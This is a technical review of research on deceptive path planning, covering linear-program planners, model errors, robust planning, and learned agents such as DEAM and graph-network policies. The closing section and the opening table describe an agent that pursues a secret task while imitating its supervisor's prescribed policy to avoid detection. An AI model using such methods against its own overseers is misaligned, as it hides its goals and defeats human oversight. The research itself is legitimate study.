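| Savas and colleagues: linear programs | Transition probabilities | The list of candidate goals | Her prior beliefs, the cost function and α |
| Karabag and colleagues: deceiving a supervisor | Transition probabilities | The agent's secret target | The policy she prescribed |
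| Chen and colleagues: dividing a team | Transition probabilities | The list of possible splits | The cost function and β |
| Ma and colleagues: decoys on an attack graph | Transition probabilities of every attack | The real targets and their value to the attacker | How rational he is |
| Kulkarni and colleagues: traps and fake targets | Every legal move | The real targets | That he doesn't know about the decoys |

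The model of the environment makes up nearly all of this data. For a drone with five possible destinations on a 49 by 49 grid, the transition model has 19,208 rows, while describing the goals and the observer takes about a dozen numbers and a rule for costs.

The researchers rarely had to fill in such a table from real-world data. Ornik and Topcu, Chen and colleagues, and, in their grid examples, Savas and colleagues all assume that moves always succeed. The main exception is the Manhattan study, whose probabilities come from recorded traffic speeds.

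### Predicting beliefs and guaranteeing arrival

The planner uses the model to predict what the observer will believe at each place and to make sure that the agent reaches its goal.

Savas and colleagues' method uses the transition probabilities in two stages. Soft value iteration uses them to work out how an honest agent would travel to each candidate goal, which gives the observer's beliefs and therefore the cost of each state. The linear programs then use them in the balance and arrival constraints. In Masters and Sardina's method, travel costs determine the beliefs, and the list of roads determines which routes exist.

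The planner needs the observer's map, even if it is out of date, to predict the observer's beliefs, and the true map to guarantee arrival. For example, if an assassin's controller tracks a convoy on a printed road map, the convoy's planner needs that map to predict what the controller will infer, but it also needs to know which bridges are closed today. The published planners use one model for both jobs, so they assume that the observer and the agent both have a correct picture of the environment.

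A method can stop using the model for one job and still need it for the other. Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024), in *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, criticise earlier methods for relying on "perfect model knowledge". Their agent sees only the part of the map within a few steps of it, and it learns by practice how to reach its goal in time. But for each visible place, the agent is also given the length of the shortest path to every candidate goal, which cannot be worked out from a few nearby cells. Its reward for exaggeration uses Savas and colleagues' observer model, which requires the costs and transition probabilities.

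The agent needs the observer model only during training, on six small grids where a full table takes little compute, but it needs the distances on every new map. Learning has therefore replaced most of the environment model's use in getting the agent to its goal, but much less of its use in predicting beliefs.

### A wall missing from the map

The 7 by 7 grid shows how a model error affects the predicted beliefs. The agent starts at (3,0), its real goal is (0,6) and the decoy is (6,6). Suppose a wall separates columns 5 and 6 on rows 2 to 6, and the observer knows about it but the planner's map leaves it out. The agent can then enter column 6 only on rows 0 and 1.

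From (4,3), the agent would have to go down two rows, cross to column 6 and climb five rows to reach the decoy, which takes 9 steps instead of 5. The decoy is still 9 steps from the start, because an agent can go along the bottom row first. The decoy's cost difference at (4,3) is 9 − 9 = 0 instead of −4, while the real goal's is still −2. The planner predicts that the observer will give the real goal a probability of 0.12, but she gives it 0.88.

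The table compares the planned and actual beliefs in the real goal on two of the routes from earlier sections. One goes up the middle column and then left. The other, which was the better exaggeration, goes up column 5 before turning left.

| Row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle column, planned | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Middle column, actual | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.9997 | 0.99995 |
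| Column 5, planned | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Column 5, actual | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

On the middle column, the last deceptive point moves from three steps before the goal to eight, so the agent reveals its goal on its second step. On column 5, the deception also ends eight steps before the goal, but after a longer walk.

No other route would have done better. The shortest trip between the two goals is now 16 steps, so Masters and Sardina's bound becomes (16 + 9 − 9) / 2 = 8. A planner with the right map would have found that almost no deception was possible from this start, and the convoy could have left from elsewhere or waited.

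The agent has no way to notice the mistake. On the middle column it never comes within two cells of the wall, and it arrives after nine steps, as planned. It would learn nothing about the wall by repeating the journey, and the observer won't tell it what she thinks.

An error in the model does not change the predicted beliefs if it adds the same amount to the cost from the start and the cost from the current cell. Suppose the grid has no wall, but a barrier at the decoy's entrance adds 4 to the cost of every approach. The cost from (4,3) to the decoy is again 9 instead of 5, but the cost from the start also rises by 4, from 9 to 13. The cost difference is still −4, and the observer still gives the real goal a probability of 0.12. The wall matters because it lies between the agent's current position and the decoy, but not on every route from the start.

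If all the costs on the map are too low by the same factor, the observer still ranks the goals in the order the planner expected, and the last deceptive point stays where it was. Only her confidence changes. For example, if every step really costs 2 instead of 1, her belief in the real goal at (4,3) falls from 0.12 to 0.02.

On a large map, a small percentage error in a distance can greatly change the predicted odds between goals if it doesn't cancel. Under the rule used for the grid, an error of one step in a cost difference changes the odds between two goals by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If the map underestimates one 200-step distance by 2 per cent, the error is four steps and the odds change by a factor of about 55. In Savas and colleagues' model, the factor is e raised to the error divided by α, so the predictions are most sensitive to error when α is small, meaning the observer expects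 the agent to be very efficient.

### A danger missing from the model

Now suppose that the planner's model has the right costs but the wrong probabilities. To mislead the observer, a drone makes a detour that is safe according to the model. In fact, the drone has a 10 per cent chance of breaking down for good on each of five steps of the detour. The planner calculates a 100 per cent chance that the drone will arrive, but the true probability is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent.

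With a correct model, Savas and colleagues' planner would never have chosen this detour, because its policy must reach the goal with the highest probability that any policy can achieve. If the direct route is safe, that probability is 1, so the constraint rules out any route with a risk of breakdown, however deceptive it is.

In the Manhattan study, the planner requires only a 0.8 probability that the drone reaches its goal. The drone could take two of the risky steps on every journey, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but not three. The planner could also choose between the two routes at random, since the constraint applies to the average over all journeys. Sending the drone on the full detour 48 per cent of the time and directly to its goal otherwise gives an arrival probability of just over 0.8. A correct model keeps the risk at the level the designer asked for, but does not remove it.

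For a team, the same error produces the wrong split. In the warehouse example, half the drones are meant to reach the middle warehouse and half the southern one. If the planner sends only the southern group by the detour, about 30 per cent of the fleet reaches the southern warehouse, 50 per cent reaches the middle one and 20 per cent breaks down. Chen and colleagues' constraints fix the fraction that arrives at each site, so a planner with the correct model would again have excluded the detour.

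Unlike the missing wall, this error becomes obvious to the operator as soon as drones fail to arrive. By then some of them are lost, so correcting the model through live trials is expensive.

### Why a simulator is not enough

Ten simulated runs of the detour could have exposed the danger, since the chance that all ten succeed is 0.59^10, or about half a per cent. Running a finished plan in a simulator is a good way to check that the agent arrives, but it doesn't reveal the missing wall, because a simulated agent on the middle column doesn't meet the wall either.

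Finding the plan is harder because the linear programs require the transition probabilities. Each state has a balance constraint that includes every state and action that can lead into that state, each multiplied by the probability of the transition. A simulator only samples next states and can't list all the ways into a state, so the planner has to estimate the probabilities by sampling every action in every state and counting the results.

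A 100 by 100 map with four actions has 40,000 state-action pairs, so sampling each pair 100 times requires 4 million calls. At a thousandth of a second per call, this takes a little over an hour. With a detailed physics simulation that needs a tenth of a second per call, it takes more than four and a half days, though several computers could share the work.

These numbers are manageable on small maps. If every action has one certain result, one simulator call for each state-action pair recovers the whole table exactly. On a map of 100 by 100 cells with eight directions of travel, that takes 80,000 calls. By comparison, Lewis and Miller's agents, which learn from experience, trained for 2.4 million steps with three candidate goals and 3 million with five, on maps of between 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 cells. A planner whose simulator can start from any state therefore has little reason to avoid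 the table on grids of this size.

The argument changes when there are many more states or actions. With a 40-minute deadline, Savas and colleagues' planner needs 80 copies of each junction, one for each half-minute. A network of 500 junctions becomes 40,000 states, and with three ways out of each junction the linear program has 120,000 unknowns, 80 times as many as before. The number of samples can stay the same if traffic is constant throughout the journey, because one set of samples serves all 80 copies of a street. If traffic changes from minute to minute, each copy needs its own set, and 100 samples per state-action pair come to 12 million.

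Continuous movement is worse, because the table would need infinitely many rows. In one of Lewis and Miller's environments, the agent picks any speed from −1 to 1 and any direction. Rounding these to 20 speeds and 36 directions would give 720 actions in each place. With 10,000 places and 100 samples per pair of place and action, a planner would need 720 million calls, and planning for a drone whose state also includes height and velocity would take far more. Rounding also introduces errors. Lewis and Miller left their model-based benchmark out of the continuous experiments because value iteration on a table doesn't apply there.

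### Estimating the model first

A planner without a table could estimate one and proceed as before, but whether that works depends on how much the errors in individual rows add up over a journey.

Suppose that the estimated and true probabilities for each action can be matched so that they disagree about the next state at most a fraction ε of the time. Over n steps, the predicted and actual journeys then stay identical with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, so the predicted probability of arrival can be wrong by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^n. The dangerous detour reaches this limit. With ε = 0.1 and n = 5, the limit is 0.41, the difference between certain arrival and a 59 per cent chance of arrival.

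For the windy cell, 100 samples typically give an ε of about 0.04. Over a 50-step journey, the limit is 0.87, which guarantees almost nothing. With 10,000 samples per row, ε is about 0.004 and the limit is 0.18, but the 100 by 100 map requires 400 million calls.

The limit is pessimistic because sampling errors are random and many of them cancel. But a planner chooses the route with the best estimates, so it tends to pick moves whose estimates are too good. Suppose every move on a map has a 1 per cent chance of permanent failure. If each move is sampled 100 times, about 37 per cent of the moves will show no failures, and the planner will treat those as safe and prefer them. A 50-step route made up entirely of such moves would look certain to succeed but would succeed 61 per cent of the time.

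An arrival constraint that requires the highest possible probability makes this worse. If two routes are equally safe but sampling error makes one look slightly safer, the constraint excludes the other, even if it deceives much better. A planner that works from estimates should probably use a fixed threshold, as in the Manhattan study, and leave a margin above it.

For ordinary planning problems, theorists have proved that estimating the table from a simulator and then planning on it needs about as few samples as any method can. The number of samples grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs, not the number of entries in the table. The 100 by 100 map has 40,000 pairs but 400 million entries, one for each combination of state, action and next state. The number of samples also grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so problems that require looking far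 ahead need many more. Known structure can greatly reduce the number. For example, if the wind is the same over the whole map, the planner can pool the samples from every cell.

These theorems concern rewards fixed in advance. In deceptive planning, the cost of a state depends on the observer's predicted belief, which the planner would have to calculate from the same estimated table. An error in one row can therefore change the costs of distant states, as the wall does.

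The Manhattan study comes closest to estimating the model before planning. Savas and colleagues planned as if their estimated travel times were exact. Their state includes only the place and time, so the planner can't use a delay on one street to predict a delay on the next, even though real congestion often affects many streets at once.

Whether delays on different streets are correlated could matter a lot for meeting a deadline. For example, a detour might cover 20 stretches of road, each taking 1.8 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 0.6 minutes, for an average total of 36 minutes. If the delays are independent, they mostly even out, and the agent meets a 40-minute deadline about 93 per cent of the time. If the same traffic jam slows every stretch together, the agent meets it only about 69 per cent of the time, below the required 80 per cent. The average and spread for each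 street are the same in both cases, so more speed data for single streets would not reveal the problem.

### Planning for the worst case

The other reply is robust planning. The designer gives the planner a set of possible transition models, and the planner looks for the policy with the best worst-case result. Flying north from the windy cell had a value of 92 when the drone reached the northern cell with probability 0.8. If the designer knows only that the probability is between 0.7 and 0.9, a robust planner uses 0.7 and calculates a value of 88. In robust dynamic programming, the planner makes a similar calculation for every action in every state each time it updates the values.

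Ornik and Topcu describe two versions of the problem, one where the unknown probabilities stay the same throughout the journey and one where they can change at every step within the set. They choose the second, which is generally easier to solve but can be too cautious because it assumes the wind will be against the drone at every step.

This kind of caution affects deceptive routes most, because they are often longer. Suppose the agent has tried every move 100 times without a failure. By a common statistical rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. A robust planner that allows for this rate on every step can guarantee only a 76 per cent chance of completing the nine-step route up the middle column, 67 per cent for the 13-step route up column 5, and 63 per cent for the 15-step trip through the decoy. If the required probability is 70 per cent, only the nine-step route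 qualifies.

With more data, the planner could again choose among all three routes. After 10,000 trials of each move without a failure, the same rule allows a failure rate of at most 0.03 per cent, and every route has a guarantee above 99 per cent. The planner needs that many trials only for moves on the routes it is considering, which is far less testing than the whole map would need.

Ornik and Topcu use robust planning to handle uncertainty about how the adversary's beliefs change and how those beliefs affect the agent's reward, but they assume the agent knows its own transition probabilities exactly. Nobody seems to have published a deceptive planner that allows for errors in its transition model, either by estimating the model with an error margin or by planning against a set of models. Savas and colleagues propose future work on sensitivity to what the agent knows about the observer,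 but not on sensitivity to the transition probabilities.

Part of the difficulty may be that arrival and deception have different worst cases. The worst model for arrival has the most dangers on the agent's route, while the worst for deception might have a wall beside the decoy, far from that route. Standard robust methods treat each row of the table separately, but in Savas and colleagues' planner, changing one row can alter the observer's beliefs everywhere.

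Ornik and Topcu's framework looks like an easier place to start. If its rule for updating the observer's belief doesn't depend on the transition model, as in their robber example, a planner could let the movement probabilities vary within a set, just as it can with the belief rule. There are more combined states than locations on the map, but the solution method would be the same.

### Replanning on the way

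An agent can also correct its model as it travels, as in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*. The planner works a few moves at a time rather than computing a whole policy in advance. It lists every possible short sequence of moves, scores each one for progress and deception, and picks one at random, favoring better scores. The agent carries out some or all of the chosen moves, and then the planner starts again. If the agent senses an obstacle, the planner assigns an infinite cost to any move into it.

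An agent that can move in four directions and plans three moves ahead has only 64 sequences to score, however large the map is. In simulations on a 375 by 375 grid, the agents headed towards a false goal, then turned to the real one at a time the designers had set. On a smaller grid, with the randomness turned down, the paths stayed close to the one from Savas and colleagues' linear program. Planning a few moves ahead can evidently come near the best path on that grid, though the comparison doesn't show what happens when the map is wrong.

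The method still assumes that the agent knows where its next few moves will take it. It also has no counterpart to the arrival constraint. The designer can penalize lateness, but that doesn't guarantee arrival by the deadline.

Replanning can also go wrong if the planner treats the agent's current position as a new start. On the 7 by 7 grid, an observer who sees the agent at (2,3) already gives the real goal a probability of 0.88. Restarting the belief formula there would reset both goals to equal probability. The planner has to keep the original starting point in the formula, even when computing a new route.

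For exaggeration and ambiguity, the receding-horizon planner measures the straight-line distance to each goal. It needs no map for this, but it ignores walls when scoring how deceptive a position is. With the wall beside column 6, the cell at (5,6) is one step from the decoy in a straight line but 11 steps away by walking around the wall. The planner would rate this cell as one of the best places to be seen, but an observer who knew about the wall would be 99.8 per cent sure of the real goal.

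## Can a planner learn to deceive by trial and error instead?

An agent without a transition model can still learn Q-functions from experience. If Q-functions were enough for deception, the agent would not need the model to reach its goal or to predict the observer's beliefs. Liu and colleagues based a method called the ambiguity model on this principle, but they computed the Q-functions from a known map in their path-planning tests. When Lewis and Miller made the agent learn the Q-functions instead, the method performed poorly. They identified the cause and proposed a fix.

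### Predicting beliefs from Q-values

The ambiguity model uses one Q-function for each candidate goal, including the decoys. Each Q-function gives the value of every move to an agent pursuing that goal. After each move, the agent subtracts the Q-value of the best available move from the Q-value of the move it made. This Q-difference is zero if the move was the best one for that goal and negative otherwise.

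For each goal, the agent adds up its Q-differences since the start of the journey. It predicts that the observer's belief in a goal is proportional to her prior belief in that goal times e raised to the goal's total.

On the 7 by 7 grid from earlier sections, the agent starts at (3,0), with its real goal in the top left corner and the decoy in the top right. Suppose the agent gains 100 for arriving and loses 1 for each step. A step up is a best move for both goals, so both Q-differences are 0 and the observer stays undecided. A step left is also a best move for the real goal, but for the decoy its value is 89, compared with 91 for a step up, so its Q-difference is −2. The predicted belief in the real goal then rises to 1 / (1 + e^−2) ≈ 0.88.

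Masters and Sardina's cost difference gives the same figure for the same cell. The two formulas always agree when every move has one certain result and there is no discounting, because a goal's total is then minus the number of steps the agent would have wasted if it were heading for that goal.

They can disagree when there is wind. A Q-difference depends on the move the agent chose, not on where it ended up, so the ambiguity model, like Chen and colleagues' method, doesn't count movement caused by a gust as evidence. But the agent has to keep a running total for each goal, because its position no longer determines the observer's beliefs.

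### Choosing the next move

For each possible move, the agent predicts the observer's new beliefs and calculates their entropy, which is highest when she thinks all the goals are equally likely. It then chooses the move that gives the highest entropy. At (3,0), a step up gives 1 bit, the maximum with two goals, and a step left gives 0.53 bits.

Entropy alone would never bring the agent to its goal. At (3,6), the top of the middle column, a step down is equally wasteful for both goals, so it keeps the observer undecided, and the agent could go up and down forever. Liu and colleagues therefore allow only moves that make progress towards the real goal. The agent then has to turn left at (3,6), and it arrives after nine steps by the same route the earlier planners found.

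(The formula they print for this test also adds the value of the agent's first move. With a reward of 10,000 for arriving, as in their experiments, almost every move would pass. The rule given here follows their explanation of the formula.)

The agent also drops candidate goals that its route has made implausible. Otherwise, when several goals are far apart, trying to stay ambiguous between all of them makes it zigzag, because each step towards one goal is a step away from another. Once the next move would gain nothing for a decoy, the agent leaves that decoy out of the entropy calculation. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, it drops three decoys at three successive turns and takes a shorter path than it would without the rule. The agent reconsiders every goal at every step, so a dropped decoy can come back. The rule can also remove every goal but the real one, so Liu and colleagues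 suggest setting a minimum number to keep.

Unlike Savas and colleagues' linear program, the agent in the ambiguity model looks only one move ahead, so it cannot weigh a revealing step now against better cover later.

### Acting irrationally

Liu and colleagues also propose an irrationality model, which credits the agent for moves that make no sense for any candidate goal. It builds on Masters and Sardina's work on recognising the goals of irrational agents.

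The irrationality measure is 1 minus the highest of the goals' Q-difference totals. It equals 1 if the agent's route so far is perfect for at least one goal, and it grows as the route becomes wasteful for all of them. To score each move, the agent rescales the move's Q-value for the real goal to lie between 0 and 1, then combines it with the irrationality measure. A weight between 0 and 1 sets the importance of irrationality.

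Suppose the agent is at (3,1) on the 7 by 7 grid, one step from its start. A step up has a rescaled Q-value of 1 and an irrationality of 1, so it scores 1 whatever the weight. A step back down has a rescaled Q-value of 0 and an irrationality of 3, so its score is three times the weight, and the agent goes back down if the weight is above a third. Unlike the ambiguity model, the irrationality model doesn't forbid moves away from the real goal, which helps to explain why its paths are so long.

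### Tests on algorithms and people

Liu and colleagues tested both models on 40 path-planning problems (eight arrangements of goals on each of five maps) and on ten maps from the game Pac-Man. A goal recognition program that did not account for deception estimated the probability of each goal at every tenth of the journey.

They scored each path by how far the most likely decoy was ahead of the real goal, on average. An honest agent scored −0.24 and the ambiguity model −0.16. The irrationality model scored −0.13 with a weight of 0.3 and −0.009 with a higher weight, which the paper gives as 0.5 in some places and 0.6 in others. All three deceptive agents did significantly better than the honest one, though the ambiguity model's result was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.04). Every score is negative, so the program usually rated the real goal as more likely than any decoy.

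The irrationality model deceived more but took longer paths. With the higher weight, some of its paths were more than four times as long as the honest path, while the ambiguity model always arrived in fewer steps.

They then ran a study with 69 people recruited online. Each person saw 38 paths, cut off after 25, 50 or 75 per cent of their length, and estimated how likely each destination was. The researchers told participants in advance that the agent might be hiding its destination. Participants took 11.5 minutes on average, or about 18 seconds per path.

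The participants were less accurate than the program, even about the honest agent, and a quarter of the way along the path their accuracy was close to chance. Early on, they also tended to rate a decoy above the honest agent's real destination, presumably because they expected a trick. With the deceptive agents, they still favoured decoys at the 75 per cent mark, by which point the program had identified the real destination.

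The deceptive models were more effective with five possible goals than with three. With three, participants judged the ambiguity model slightly more accurately than the honest agent at 75 per cent of the path, a difference of less than three points that Liu and colleagues attribute to noise. They give no significance tests for the human results. As in Savas and colleagues' studies, cutting each path at a percentage of its own length favours agents that take long detours. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that participants had little incentive to try hard.

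### Learning the Q-functions

The ambiguity model contains no transition probabilities, so in principle it doesn't matter where the Q-functions come from. For path planning, Liu and colleagues used value iteration, which computes them from the transition model. For Pac-Man they used Q-learning, a model-free method, and approximated each Q-value as a weighted sum of game features. Deceiving the observer was easier in Pac-Man than in path planning, but the two tasks differ too much for this to show that learned Q-functions are as good as computed ones.

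Q-learning adjusts one Q-value after each move. Suppose the drone's estimate for flying north from the windy cell is 80, and it corrects a tenth of any error. It flies north and reaches the northern cell, which is worth 100, so the estimate rises to 80 + 0.1 × (100 − 80) = 82. Next time the wind blows it into a side cell worth 60, and the estimate falls to 82 + 0.1 × (60 − 82) = 79.8. After many attempts, the estimate settles near the true value of 92, with some fluctuation.

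But Q-learning improves its estimate of a move's value in a state only when the agent makes that move there, or in a similar state if it generalises. Value iteration updates every state, however rarely an agent would visit it.

Lewis and Miller found that this difference makes the ambiguity model fail. In their model-free version, a separate subagent learns to reach each candidate goal honestly. As a subagent improves, it spends more and more of its training near its own best route, but the deceptive route usually runs between these honest ones. Lewis and Miller mapped the places the subagents visited during training and found that these places overlapped little with the final deceptive path.

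For example, on the 7 by 7 grid one subagent might learn to go left along the bottom row and then up, while the other learns to go right and then up. Both routes are optimal, so neither subagent has much reason to visit the top of the middle column, where the deceptive agent needs accurate values for both goals.

When the values are poor, the agent can't tell which moves make progress, so the rule against moving away from the real goal stops working. The predicted beliefs are also wrong, so the agent's moves may not deceive anyone. In one of Lewis and Miller's examples, the agent circled near its start until it happened to reach familiar territory. In another, halfway through its journey, it moved away from its real goal without moving towards any decoy. Sometimes the agent never reached its real goal.

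Small errors can also build up, because the agent predicts beliefs from the sum of its Q-differences. If the learned difference between two goals is wrong by 0.1 in the same direction at every step, the total is wrong by 5 after 50 steps, and the predicted odds between those goals are wrong by a factor of about 150. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, but neighbouring states that the agent has rarely visited are likely to have similar errors.

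### Practising the deceptive route

Lewis and Miller's fix is the deceptive exploration ambiguity model (DEAM), which trains all the subagents together and uses the deceptive policy to choose the moves. The agent therefore practises what it will eventually do. Each subagent is an actor-critic learner with two neural networks, an actor that proposes moves and a critic that estimates their Q-values.

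At each step of training, DEAM does the following:

1. Every subagent proposes one move towards its own goal.
2. DEAM discards proposals that don't make enough progress towards the real goal, using the same rule as the ambiguity model.
3. For each remaining proposal, it predicts the observer's beliefs from the critics' Q-values and calculates their entropy.
4. It picks a proposal at random, favouring those with high entropy.
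5. It makes the move and receives one reward for each candidate goal.
6. Every subagent stores the move, the result and the reward for its own goal, and later learns from them.

A temperature controls the randomness in step 4. DEAM picks each move with probability proportional to e^(entropy/temperature). If two moves have entropies of 1 and 0.53, it picks the more ambiguous one 62 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and 99 per cent of the time at 0.1. Lewis and Miller start the temperature at 1 and multiply it by 0.9 after each round of training, so it takes about 22 rounds to reach 0.1.

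DEAM includes this randomness because always picking the move with the highest entropy locks in early mistakes. Suppose one untrained subagent starts with very large Q-values. Any move that another subagent proposes then looks very bad for the first subagent's goal, which makes the predicted beliefs lopsided and the entropy low. The first subagent's own proposals don't have this problem, so DEAM picks them too often, the subagent collects more reward, and its advantage grows. When the temperature started too low or fell too quickly, DEAM behaved erratically and took long paths.

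Sharing experience in step 6 also makes training more efficient. If three honest subagents split 2.4 million training moves equally, each would learn from 800,000, whereas DEAM's subagents all learn from every move. Lewis and Miller note that the original ambiguity model could also share experience, but would still practise in the wrong places. They didn't test the two changes separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

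The short list of proposals lets DEAM handle continuous movement, where the agent can't compare every possible move. DEAM calculates Q-differences against the actor's own choice instead of the best possible move. But the list may leave out a good move. Suppose an agent in open ground has one goal ahead to the left and the other ahead to the right, and each subagent proposes heading straight for its own goal. Neither subagent proposes going straight ahead between the goals, so the agent can stay ambiguous only by alternating between the two proposals.

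### How well DEAM works

Lewis and Miller used the same 40 path-planning problems as Liu and colleagues. They added 32 problems with continuous movement on four of the five maps, leaving out the maze because even an honest agent took too long to learn it. They compared DEAM with an honest agent and two versions of the ambiguity model, one computed by value iteration from the true map and one learned by actor-critic subagents.

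The table gives averages for the 40 problems with discrete moves. Fewer steps after the last deceptive point are better.

| Agent | Observer's belief in the real goal | Path cost | Steps after the last deceptive point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.74 | 60.6 | 29.0 |
| Ambiguity model, computed from the map | 0.65 | 69.7 | 21.8 |
| Ambiguity model, learned | 0.61 | 124 | 80.0 |
| DEAM | 0.62 | 76.1 | 24.9 |

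The learned ambiguity model seems to be the most deceptive, partly because it sometimes never reaches its goal and so doesn't give it away. It also travelled much further after the observer had identified its goal. With continuous movement, it took 83.9 steps on average after the last deceptive point, compared with 39.1 for the honest agent and 30.3 for DEAM.

DEAM and the version that used the true map didn't differ significantly in path cost or in the observer's belief, and Lewis and Miller conclude that DEAM deceives equally well. But with only 40 problems, the comparison could have missed a modest difference, and the version with the map did slightly better on average in path cost and in steps after the last deceptive point.

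In their headline figures, DEAM reaches its goal at 1.1 times the cost of the best honest path and the learned ambiguity model at 1.6 times, but they don't say how they averaged these. Dividing the averages in the table gives about 1.26 and 2.05, and on their training curves the learned ambiguity model ends at about 4. Those curves average the ratio over every problem, including those where the agent never arrives and its cost keeps growing. If nine problems had a ratio of 1.5 and one failure had a ratio of 26, the average would be about 4 and the median 1.5. The figure of 4 therefore reflects how often the method fails, and a lower figure is probably closer to its typical performance.

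DEAM's paths settled down after about 70 per cent of its training. The learned ambiguity model's never did in the time allowed.

When Lewis and Miller loosened the rule about progress towards the real goal, DEAM's goal became harder to infer, but the agent wandered between the goals without arriving. They therefore used the strictest setting, which leaves the designer little room to increase deception by accepting a longer path.

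### Racing a pirate

Lewis and Miller also tested the agents against an opponent who acts on what he sees, in a scenario from Nichols and colleagues. The agent carries a valuable item to its goal. A pirate starts at a random place, moves as fast as the agent, and heads for whichever goal he currently thinks is most likely to be the agent's. He wins if he can intercept the agent at its goal.

On the discrete maps, the pirate captured DEAM in 54.0 per cent of trials, the ambiguity model with the true map in 57.1 per cent, the honest agent in 64.5 per cent and the learned ambiguity model in 79.5 per cent. Each agent had 400 trials, ten per problem, so chance could easily explain the three-point gap between the first two. The learned ambiguity model did worse than the honest agent because its detours gave the pirate time to overtake it even when he started in the wrong direction.

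The benefit over honesty was smaller than Lewis and Miller had expected, and they found two causes. Some of DEAM's detours lowered the pirate's confidence in the real goal but left it as his best guess, so he kept going the same way while the agent lost time. This often happened near the end of a journey. In other cases, DEAM convinced him that it was heading for a decoy, but the decoy was on his way to the real goal, so the mistake did not slow him down. Entropy measures only how uncertain the pirate is, but to avoid such moves, the agent would need to know where he is and predict where a false belief would send him.

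### A map behind the scoring

DEAM learns without a map, but Lewis and Miller needed one to evaluate it. They measured deception with Masters and Sardina's goal recognition formula, which compares distances on the known map, and the pirate planned his routes with a model of the environment. This makes the test fairer in one respect, because the agent's learned Q-values had to mislead an observer who used correct distances. But this evaluation wouldn't be possible in an unmapped environment. No people took part in these tests.

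Learning in the real environment could correct for the wall that was missing from the planner's map. An agent that practises on the 7 by 7 grid and tries to reach the decoy will run into the wall, and its Q-function for the decoy will come to reflect the longer route. But DEAM concentrates its practice on the deceptive route, and a route up the middle column never comes near that wall. The decoy's Q-values on the middle column are right only if the agent has made enough trips to the decoy, most likely early in training while the temperature is high. Lewis and Miller include obstacles in their maps but do not report how accurate the decoys' Q-values are.

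Each DEAM agent also learns only one map with one set of goals, so if the convoy moves to another city, a new agent must train for another 2.4 to 3 million moves.

### Practising on small maps for use on large ones

Fatemi and colleagues aimed to train an agent once and use it on maps it had never seen. The agent treats a map as a graph, a set of places joined by links, and sees only the places around it. For each visible place, it receives the distances to the real goal and the decoy, whether it has already been there, and the number of steps left before a deadline.

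A graph neural network uses these numbers to choose a move. Each layer updates the description of every place by combining it with the descriptions of its neighbours, so after four layers a description includes information from places up to four links away. The network applies the same calculation at every place, so it can run on a map of any size.

They trained one policy for exaggeration and one for ambiguity, on three 8 by 8 grids and three 16 by 16 grids. Training took 98,304 journeys, each with a randomly chosen grid, start, goal, decoy and deadline. The deadline fell between the length of the shortest path and that of a trip through the decoy. On the 7 by 7 grid, that would be between 9 and 15 steps.

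The agent earns a reward for deception only the first time it visits each place, so it can't collect more by going in circles. It earns 1 for reaching its goal. If it misses the deadline, it loses 1 and forfeits all its rewards for deception. These rules encourage the agent to arrive on time but, unlike the constraints in a linear program, don't guarantee that it will.

The training rewards still depend on the map. For exaggeration, the reward is the observer's belief in the likeliest decoy minus her belief in the real goal, both calculated with Savas and colleagues' formula. For ambiguity, with one decoy, the reward is:

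1 − (difference between the distances to the two goals) / (distance between the goals)

The distances are the lengths of shortest paths, so this reward needs no probabilities, but it does need the map.

Fatemi and colleagues first tried Savas and colleagues' ambiguity cost, but the agent had trouble learning from it. They think the signal was too weak far from the goals. The 7 by 7 grid has a related problem under the old cost, where an agent that moves from column 0 to column 1 improves its score by only 0.06 out of a possible 2, so it gets little feedback that it is going the right way. Under the new reward, each column closer to the middle adds a third of a point. A linear program doesn't need this feedback because it considers all the routes at once.

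The policies transferred well to new maps, including larger ones. Every path from the exaggeration policy visited the decoy before the goal. The operator can also adjust how much the agent deceives by changing the deadline during the journey. With no spare time, the agent takes a shortest path, and it deceives more as the spare time grows to 30, 60 and 90 steps.

In the last experiment, the agent moved through a simulated forest instead of a grid. It built its own graph from the trees it could see, with links that ran midway between neighbouring trees. The designers gave it straight-line distances to the goal and the decoy, so it needed no map of the trees. The policies worked without further training. Straight-line distance approximates walking distance well in a forest because an agent can go round any tree in a few steps.

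These results are less conclusive about deception itself than Lewis and Miller's. Fatemi and colleagues chose the starts and goals by hand to show the agent's abilities, and present the results on new maps as pictures of paths. They didn't test those paths on people or on any observer other than the one used in the training rewards.

The case for learning is also weaker on a grid, where a planner can compute the exact shortest distance from each place to each goal. Those distances are all the data Masters and Sardina's heat map needs. The trained network's advantages are that it decides quickly from a local view and that its policy doesn't need recalculating when the goal, the decoy or the deadline changes.

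### Borrowing moves from a simulator

An agent with a simulator can also deceive without learning anything in advance. *Simulator-Driven Deceptive Control via Path Integral Approach* (Patil, Karabag and colleagues, 2023) returns to the agent that deceives its supervisor. The agent seeks both a low cost on its own secret task and a low KL divergence from the prescribed policy. A weight, λ, sets the importance of staying hidden.

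At each step, the agent simulates many journeys from its current position, following the supervisor's prescribed policy in all of them. The policy is partly random, so the journeys differ, and some happen to suit the agent's secret aims. The agent weights each journey by e^(−cost/λ), picks one at random in proportion to the weights, and makes that journey's first move. Then it repeats the process from its new position.

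Suppose λ is 2 and four simulated journeys have costs of 0, 2, 2 and 5. Their weights are 1, 0.37, 0.37 and 0.08, so the agent copies the first journey 55 per cent of the time, each of the next two 20 per cent and the last about 5 per cent. With a much larger λ, it would choose among them almost evenly and behave like an obedient agent. The disguise works because the supervisor's own policy produced every one of the agent's moves in a simulation. Patil and colleagues prove that the agent's choices approach the best possible as the number of simulations grows.

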